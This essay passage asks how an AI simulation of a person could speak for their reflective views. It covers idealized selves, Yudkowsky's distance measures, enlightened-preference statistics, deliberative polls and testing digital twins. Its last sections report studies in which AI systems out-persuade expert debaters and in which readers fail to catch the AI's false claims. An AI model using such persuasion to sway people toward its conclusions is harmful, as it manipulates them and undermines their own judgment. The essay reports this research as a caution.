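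A reader of the essay argued that betting on convergence, the idea that all paths of reflection lead to the same place, is risky for people with firm convictions. If the paths don't converge, someone who already cares deeply about something could lose it by deferring to a procedure they barely understand. The reader therefore accepted the argument for always betting on convergence, that you gain if it's true and lose nothing if it's false, only for people without firm convictions.

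A builder therefore can't make a simulation Ana's representative just by designing it carefully. Ana has to decide how much authority to give it. But Carlsmith's conclusion doesn't make all her choices equally good evidence of what she wants. If Ana chose in a rage, she would be in the same position as Fred, so Rosati's ordinary good conditions still matter. Some people can't choose at all, including S, the patient in a vegetative state. Someone else then has to decide which version of her to heed, and should admit that this is a decision and not a result of the simulation.

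### Choosing among many ideal selves

One philosopher sympathetic to subjectivism reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, using the example of Greenie, who wants health, happiness and close relationships and cares strongly about the environment. A fully informed and consistent Greenie could be a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a green-technology investor or a conservationist. She could also be a happy eco-terrorist with many friends in the movement. The conservationist and the terrorist would be horrified by each other, but neither has made a factual mistake or contradicted herself.

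More information won't necessarily narrow these options, because it removes those that rest on an error but also adds some the person had never considered, such as a kiwi fruit they would love if they tried it.

The philosopher rejects breaking the tie by choosing the ideal self most like the actual Greenie. Likeness could mean keeping the most values, the strongest ones or those she has held longest, and the closest self may depend on which measure we use. Likeness also seems a poor reason to trust an ideal self, since we idealize people because they are often wrong. On this view, each ideal self is equally Greenie, with her errors removed.

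The ideal selves could instead vote. The philosopher thinks some voting rule could probably always produce an answer, but the actual Greenie couldn't work out the result. She also might not care about it, since the voters could favour the same option for incompatible reasons. The philosopher prefers to let the actual Greenie look over her ideal selves and choose one to trust. The chosen self then acts like a trustee, using its own judgment on her behalf.

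This seems to leave the final choice to the person whose ignorance made idealization necessary. The philosopher replies that Greenie is choosing only among selves that are already informed and consistent, so her ignorance can no longer lead her to an irrational option. Her choice could still be harmful, because she might feel that the eco-terrorist is her true self, and the proposal would let her choose it.

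The proposal works only if there is a fact about which self Greenie would choose. The philosopher accepts that the problem would remain if this choice were also indeterminate. Carlsmith's worry about the weather and breakfast also applies to this choice. Moreover, nobody could survey every self they might become.

A builder could still try a smaller version with the real Ana. Suppose one simulated Ana read only the written briefing and would give the living 60 units, while another spent a year in the future and would give them 45. Each could explain its answer in a page. Ana could then decide which simulation to trust, or reject both. It would be worth asking her again on another day, with the pages in the opposite order. If she switches from one simulation to the other, the builder should say so and report both answers.

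### Distance, spread and muddle

The tests so far ask whether an improved self speaks for the person, yes or no. Yudkowsky treats it as a matter of degree. His "distance" depends both on how hard the conclusion would be to explain to the person and on how firm the steps towards it were. He calls the person's actual decision "ground zero" and divides the rest into three ranges:

- At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion.
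- At medium distance, the person would need a lot of education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in hindsight.
- At long distance, the person can't understand the conclusion at all. It doesn't annoy or outrage them, because it means nothing to them.

Fred's preference for box B is at short distance, and Yudkowsky places Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium distance. He suspects we would consider that change short distance too if people routinely modified their own minds. So distance depends partly on what kinds of change people are used to. Galaxy Joe's mirrors are at long distance.

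Distance depends on why an answer changes, not on how much it changes. The distance is short if Ana's answer drops from 80 to 20 because she had misread the question. Even a drop from 80 to 79 is a long distance if the reason for it is one she couldn't understand.

Yudkowsky uses two further measures. "Spread" is the variation among possible outcomes, and it can arise even in small matters. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict. "Muddle" is self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want a banana if they had one, and would complain if they didn't. Fred would be muddled if he refused even to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was still indignant to find box A empty.

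The spread is low if 20 simulated Anas all give between 58 and 62 units to the living, and high if their answers range from 20 to 90. Ana is muddled if each simulated Ana regrets her answer as soon as she hears it and wants the opposite.

Wishing to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. Someone who doesn't know what kind of person to become may have many different possible futures. But someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the question open instead of guessing, and to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

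These measures separate galaxy Joe from the less hateful Fred, but they don't clearly separate Fred from the egoist. After reading the novel, the former altruist would find egoism obvious in hindsight, just as Fred would find it obvious that he shouldn't kill Steve, so by that description both changes are at medium distance. Yudkowsky also mentions firm steps, which might distinguish the two changes, but he doesn't say what makes a step firm. He called the measures ad hoc and expected better ones to replace them.

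A later proposal, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, includes degrees of identity in a formula. It simulates every possible continuation of a person and combines what they value, weighting each by how likely it is, how good its decisions are by the person's own standards, and how far it preserves the person's "agential identity". A continuation loses identity when its values change for reasons other than the person's own standards for deciding what to value, such as noise, bias or mere association. A reader objected that one person's bias may be another's taste, and that much of what makes people unique lies in such distortions. The author replied that a distortion is any change that the person's own higher standards didn't produce. That makes identity depend on a kind of approval, which again raises Carlsmith's question of why a person's wishes about their wishes should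 take priority.

The weights themselves can also decide the answer. As a much simplified example, suppose one continuation of Ana says 60 and has a weight of 0.9, while a more distant one says 20 and has a weight of 0.3. The weighted average is:

(0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 20) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 50

Halving the distant continuation's weight raises the average to about 54. Someone has to decide how quickly the weight should fall as the person changes, and neither continuation would give the average as its answer.

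### Advice and warnings

Yudkowsky still gives distant selves some weight, but he thinks distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". He supposes an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

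He explains the difference by how much each instruction restricts which futures remain possible. Avoiding a narrow set of futures leaves almost all others open, while aiming for one rules out nearly all others. For the same reason, he would require less agreement across humanity as a whole to prevent something specific than to bring it about.

Some invented numbers give a further reason for the rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a very distant Ana's advice reflects something the actual Ana cares about, and that following it would then be worth 100. Otherwise it is worth nothing, so its expected value is:

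0.1 × 100 = 10

Even when the actual Ana trusts two pieces of the distant Ana's advice equally, she should consider what each costs to follow. She should refuse to spend 40, much of the fund, on a project that nobody understands, but she should listen to a warning against destroying a disused seed bank, which costs only 1 to keep.

The rule works well in Steve's case because sparing him does little harm and leaves Fred free to change his mind later, whereas killing him can't be undone. A builder can therefore act on a prediction about a less hateful Fred without being sure that this version fully represents the actual Fred.

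### What the rule leaves unsettled

Obeying a warning can sometimes mean a large loss. If obeying the warning about the seed bank also meant a loss of 40, then by the same calculation Ana should ignore it. The rule depends on people usually losing less by leaving something alone than by changing it, and a builder has to check whether that is true in each case.

It can also be unclear what counts as a warning. "Don't stop feeding S" and "continue feeding S" are the same request, though only the first is phrased as a warning. Galaxy Joe's remark about the puppies has the same problem. It is a warning, so by Yudkowsky's rule it should still carry some weight even when it comes from a distant version of Joe. If the actual Joe can wait, he might create neither world yet and keep both options open. But if he has to choose between the puppies and the mirrors, warning him against the puppies amounts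 to telling him to build the mirrors.

Many small warnings can also add up to an instruction. There are 101 ways to divide Ana's fund between the living and the future in whole units, so 100 warnings that each rule out a different division leave only one. If each warning needs little support because it rules out so little, a distant Ana could dictate the answer without meeting the higher standard for "do this". The builder therefore has to judge the warnings together, by how much choice they leave.

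Yudkowsky doesn't say how quickly either kind of advice should come to count for less, or how to measure the distance. He also doesn't let the actual person's objection settle every case. Between people, he accepts Fred's refusal as final. But if a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous and then grants it because Fred angrily insists, Yudkowsky doesn't think the genie has helped Fred. He says different precautions apply to genies and humans.

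A builder who takes the simulation's answer to Ana is still a human dealing with another human, even if the simulation is far more capable than either of them. Under Yudkowsky's rule for people, the builder may explain the answer as well as they can, but shouldn't claim to be acting for Ana if she still disagrees.

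## Checking the simulation against people who did learn or reflect

Ana might reject the simulation's answer because the simulation is wrong about her, or because she hasn't had the year of thought that would have changed her mind. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the answer with what she concludes after reflecting fully, which nobody has ever observed for anyone. They can only observe people who read a briefing, discuss an issue for a weekend or live for another ten years. Comparisons with these people can check small improvements, but a simulation that correctly predicts how an hour's reading affects Ana may still be wrong about the effect of a century of thought.

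### Statistical estimates of informed opinion

Political scientists have long tried to estimate what the public would think if it knew more. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, did so with American election surveys from 1988 and 1992. His method informs nobody. It relies on surveys that ask people about their opinions and backgrounds and also test their political knowledge, for instance by asking which party controls Congress. Researchers then compare well-informed people with less informed people who are otherwise similar. A simple version of the equation is:

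log-odds of support = *a* + *b* × knowledge + *c* × trait + *d* × knowledge × trait

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that someone supports a policy. The last term lets the relationship between knowledge and opinion vary with people's traits. After estimating *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the survey, researchers set everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, keep the traits the same and recalculate the probabilities.

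Suppose the question is whether the living should get more than half of the public fund, knowledge runs from 0 to 1, and the only trait is whether someone has children. Let *a* = 1, *b* = −2, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1.5. Ana has children and a knowledge score of 0.5, so her log-odds are 1 − 1 + 0.75 = 0.75, a probability of 68%. With full knowledge, her log-odds are 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, or 62%. Ben has the same score but no children, and his probability falls from 50% to 27%.

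In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) applies the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. Among those who reported voting, 49.4% had chosen to remain. The modelled share for remain is 54.5% when everyone's knowledge is set to the maximum. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that a democracy could count such modelled votes instead of the ones people cast, though he claims only that the idea deserves further investigation.

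Ahlstrom-Vij recognizes that choosing which traits to hold fixed also means deciding what makes someone the person they are. If the model held no traits fixed, it would estimate the same average effect of knowledge for everyone, with nothing specific to Ana, and if it held all her attitudes fixed, knowledge could not change any of them. The choice of traits therefore involves the same conflict between fidelity and idealization. Ahlstrom-Vij keeps demographic facts and a few commitments such as party and religion. When he drops party and union membership, support for remaining rises to 55.7%. When he instead adds people's scores on a scale of authoritarianism, it rises only to 51.9%, so adding one trait removes about half of the effect. He would normally leave authoritarianism out, because how informed people become may affect whether such a disposition ever shows itself. Someone who considers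 the disposition part of who a voter is could reasonably disagree.

The "informed Ana" of such a model is a group of informed people who resemble her on the chosen traits. Those traits don't include her 80 or her belief about people whose needs she can see, so a woman with the same background and the opposite belief would get the same prediction. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a blog post on applying the method to consumers, suggests that what statisticians call the error term might be better described as "person-specific preferences". One can ignore these preferences in an election and look at the overall result, because everybody has to live with the same policy, but they may be most of what matters in a simulation of Ana.

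Adding more traits to the model helps only up to a point. Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum model already estimates 67 quantities from 1,467 people with complete answers, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten people per quantity. Twenty yes-or-no facts about Ana would define more than a million possible profiles, and most surveys would include nobody else with her profile.

The estimate may also overstate the effect of knowledge. People who know a lot about politics may be more curious or have better-informed friends, and these differences may explain some of the difference in their opinions. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, avoided this problem by running experiments alongside ordinary surveys. If researchers choose at random who learns a fact, such as that the crime rate has fallen, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so any reliable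 difference in their opinions comes from learning it. Gilens found that many Americans hold political views they would not hold if they knew such facts.

He also found that tests of general political knowledge don't adequately capture the effect of specific facts. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the exact questions on a test matter little, because people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. That is plausible for parties and political leaders, but someone could get a perfect score on such a test without knowing how often long-term funds survive. For Ana's question, an experiment that gives people the records of actual funds would be a much better guide than a regression on general knowledge.

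### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, in which researchers ask a representative sample of people for their opinions on an issue. They then give the participants good information and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Finally, they ask the same questions again. Unlike the regression, the poll records what each participant thought before and after learning about and discussing the issue.

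Althaus objects that a few days can't make people fully informed, because well-informed people have also acquired ways of thinking, and a store of political knowledge that affects how they interpret anything new. If he is right, the two methods estimate different things. The regression describes people who have typically followed politics for years, while the poll describes people who have just spent a few days learning about an issue. A builder who gives Ana's twin a briefing should therefore compare the twin with poll participants. The regression is a better comparison for a twin that has supposedly spent years following the subject, though still a rough one.

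Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same people and got broadly similar estimates. In both, political awareness strongly affected individuals' opinions but usually changed the overall result only modestly, because changes in opposite directions tended to cancel out. On a significant minority of issues, though, collective opinion moved substantially. Since the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is some reason to trust both, at least about the public as a whole.

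Because individual changes can cancel out, overall opinion is a weak test of a simulation. Suppose good information moved Ana from 80 to 60 and Ben from 30 to 50. Their average would stay at 55, so a simulation that left both of them where they started would still predict it correctly. Ahlstrom-Vij reports later figures from Althaus that suggest this matters in practice. Across survey questions, full information changed the average individual's predicted opinion by 12.8 percentage points, but collective opinion by only 6.5.

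Researchers could use a deliberative poll to test digital twins directly. They would build a twin of each participant before the event, give the twins the same reading, and simulate discussions among them. A control group of people who only answered the questions twice would show how much opinions change without the event. The poll could also provide the evidence that was missing for Ana and Ben by showing whether people who start near 80 and near 30 end up close together once they know more. The discussions would be the hardest part to match, because a participant's view may depend on a remark by someone at their table. The researchers might therefore also give each twin a transcript of what its participant heard.

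### Comparing a twin with the person's later views

The twins in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues changed their attitudes too little when asked to consider the other side of an issue. That result is useful for judging the average size of the change, but someone building a twin of one person also needs to know whether the twins of the most persuadable people changed most. They might have, even if all the twins changed too little.

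Researchers can test whether the simulation predicts how people's answers change by correlating each person's change with that of their simulated twin. Changes are harder to predict than single answers because each change contains the random error of both answers. If Ana's answer varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 units, the difference between two of her answers will vary with a standard deviation of about 7 (5 × √2), even if her view hasn't changed. Asking each question in several ways before and after would reduce this noise.

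In a longer test, the builder saves the model, Ana's data and the instructions, and records what the twin predicts she will think in five years, without showing her the prediction. Five years later, the builder asks Ana. Suppose her original answer was 80, the twin predicted 60, and she now says 64. The twin is off by 4, while a forecast of no change is off by 16. But if people similar to Ana lowered their answers by 15 over the same period, subtracting 15 from her original answer gives 65, which is off by only 1. The twin's prediction would then have added nothing to her original answer and the general trend. A fair test therefore needs to compare the twin with both simple forecasts, and to include many people besides Ana.

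Like this test, the mega-study compared twins built from people's earlier answers with the same people's later answers. But the later questions were new, so the low correlations reflect both errors about what people originally thought and any changes since. To measure change, researchers have to ask the same question both times.

Old letters and messages allow a quicker version of this test. One research team imitated its lead author using an archive of messages from 2013 to 2024. A twin could be built from the early messages and its predictions compared with what he wrote later. But a current language model has also been trained on text from those later years, which may show which opinions became more popular after 2018. The twin could then appear to predict a change of mind partly because of that information. An older model, trained only on text from before the change, would avoid this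 problem but would probably make a worse twin.

The freeze also has to apply to the right things. If Ana spends the five years reading about public funds and her twin reads nothing, a wrong prediction may only show that the twin lacked her information. She could keep a list of what she read and give it to the twin at the end, without her comments. Even a twin that passed this test might not be predicting what Ana would conclude on reflection. Her answer could have fallen because she had a grandchild, joined a campaign or lost her job, and getting older doesn't necessarily make her more thoughtful.

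### What the data can't show about one person

All these tests share a limit, which *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) sets out formally. The effect of a treatment, such as a briefing, on a person is the difference between the answer they would give with it and the answer they would give without it, but researchers only ever see one of the two. A randomized experiment can estimate the average effect by giving the briefing to a random half of a large group and comparing the two halves' average answers, but it doesn't reveal the effect on any one person.

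In an invented example, four people would give the living 80, 60, 40 and 20 units without a briefing. With one, they would give 70, 50, 30 and 10, in some order. Everyone may have come down by 10. Or the person at 80 may have dropped to 10 and the person at 60 to 30, while the person at 40 rose to 50 and the person at 20 to 70. The average falls from 50 to 40 either way, and a large experiment would show the same set of answers in both cases.

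Laudy gives an example with 1,000 people and two simulators. On a scale where higher is better, people average 6 with a treatment and 5 without it, and both simulators match the full spread of answers in each condition. In one simulator, a person's answer with the treatment closely tracks their answer without it, and 87% of people benefit. In the other, the two answers are negatively correlated, and 61% benefit while 39% are worse off. Both simulators pass the same tests against observable data, but their predictions of who would benefit differ.

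Asking Ana before and after she reads the briefing mostly avoids the problem if the reading takes an hour. Apart from noise, her earlier answer is a reasonable substitute for what she would say now if she hadn't read it. If the two answers are ten years apart, the earlier one is a poor substitute, because she would have changed in that time even without the reading.

Laudy arranges the possible tests of a simulator in order of how much they support:

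- The simulated answers as a group should have the same distribution as people's.
- They should also match within subgroups, such as people of the same age and education.
- Each simulated person should predict the answer the real person gave.
- The average effect of a treatment in the simulation should match the effect in a randomized experiment.
- Researchers should then vary the assumptions that no data can test, and report how much the results depend on them.

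Current twins have trouble with the easier tests. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed reliably from the people's on 105 of 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average was typically off by about as much as an average from only ten people would be. So someone who wants the average opinion of informed people might do just as well by briefing ten real people and asking them. Specialists who were asked to predict the twins' behaviour generally failed, which is a good reason to run these tests rather than rely on expert judgment. Laudy says that no simulator based on a language model has passed the full series of tests for a specific causal question.

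Even good results support only claims about conditions similar to those tested. When a simulator is used in a condition where nobody has checked its predictions, Laudy adds an "extrapolation penalty" to its measured error. The penalty should be small when the new condition is like the tested one, and may be large when the treatment is new to the simulator or works through a different mechanism. A twin that predicts Ana's response to one report on funds will probably do reasonably well with another, but a year of thought involves processes that reading a report may hardly involve, such as getting bored with an argument or returning to it after a bereavement. Laudy also warns that errors may compound over many steps even if each step is accurate when tested alone.

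A language model's answers contain some randomness, so a builder who runs Ana's twin once with the briefing and once without will see a difference even if the briefing has no effect. Laudy lists ways of linking the two runs, such as fixing the source of randomness or asking for both answers in a single prompt, but none of these methods provides evidence about how Ana's own two answers are related.

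The builder can therefore collect good evidence that a briefing lowers the share for the living among people like Ana, and roughly by how much. The claim that this briefing would lower Ana's own answer by 20 also depends partly on an assumption, which the builder should state.

### Asking the person to review the conclusion

Ana is still available, so the builder could show her the simulation's conclusion and reasons and ask whether she agrees. Her agreement is one test of whether the simulation speaks for her, but it may only show that the simulation is good at convincing her.

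Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this ability against human persuaders, including 56 top debaters. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. They moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

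The participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

A simulation of Ana might sway her even though it only has to explain its conclusion. Those AI systems were instructed to persuade by providing information, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people moved. A thorough explanation of why the living should get 45 units would also contain many claims. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who, like Ana, knew less about the issue, and those are the people whose reflection someone would most want to simulate. The experiment didn't test how people respond to a model of themselves. Ana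 might trust hers more than she would trust a stranger, or she might find it unsettling.

Some invented numbers show how persuasion weakens the evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that 45 is what Ana would conclude on her own. If she read only a plain statement of the reasons, she would agree with probability 0.8 if it is her conclusion and 0.3 if it isn't. Her agreement would raise the probability that it is hers to:

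0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Now a skilful simulation presents the case, and the probabilities of agreement become 0.9 and 0.7. The result is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56

Ana is now more likely to agree, but the builder learns almost nothing from her agreement. But if she refuses even the skilful simulation, the probability that the conclusion is hers falls to 0.25, or 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3). A builder who uses a persuasive simulation should therefore take Ana's objections much more seriously than her agreement.

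### Reviews that are harder to win by persuasion

When the simulated improvement is small, the builder can check the simulation without showing the person its arguments. The real Ana reads the briefing her twin read and writes down her answer before the builder reveals the twin's. If both answer 60, neither has influenced the other, although the briefing may have influenced both. This should be the standard method whenever the person has time to read what the simulation read.

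When the reasoning is too long for that, Ana can at least record her own view and her reasons before she sees anything from the simulation. The builder can then show her three unlabeled conclusions of equal length with their reasons, perhaps one from her twin, one from Ben's twin and one from the generic model. If Ana and many others like her choose their own twin's conclusion about a third of the time, they are doing no better than chance, and the twins' conclusions aren't recognizably theirs. Ana's choice alone would mean little, since she has a one-in-three chance of picking her twin's by luck. The test doesn't work if all three conclusions are the same, as they may be when the facts settle the question.

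Limiting how much the simulation can write also helps somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to messages of human length at human speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the system was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. But those debaters still moved people by nearly 10 points, so even a brief explanation isn't neutral. Since readers can't reliably identify false claims, someone else should check the explanation before Ana sees it. Telling her that an AI wrote it isn't enough, because earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite didn't find that such labels make messages less persuasive.

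The builder could also ask Ana again months later whether she agrees with the simulation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, an AI increased donations to charity much more than professional fundraisers did, but no effect was detectable after about four and a half months. If Ana still agrees with the simulation after ten months, the immediate force of the conversation is less likely to be the reason.

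If she has gone back to 80, the builder has to find out whether the persuasion wore off or she forgot facts that she would still consider important. Showing her a short list of those facts, without the simulation's arguments or conclusion, would help. If the list alone brings her back to about 45, the facts were probably what changed her mind. If she stays at 80, her earlier agreement probably depended on how the simulation put its case.
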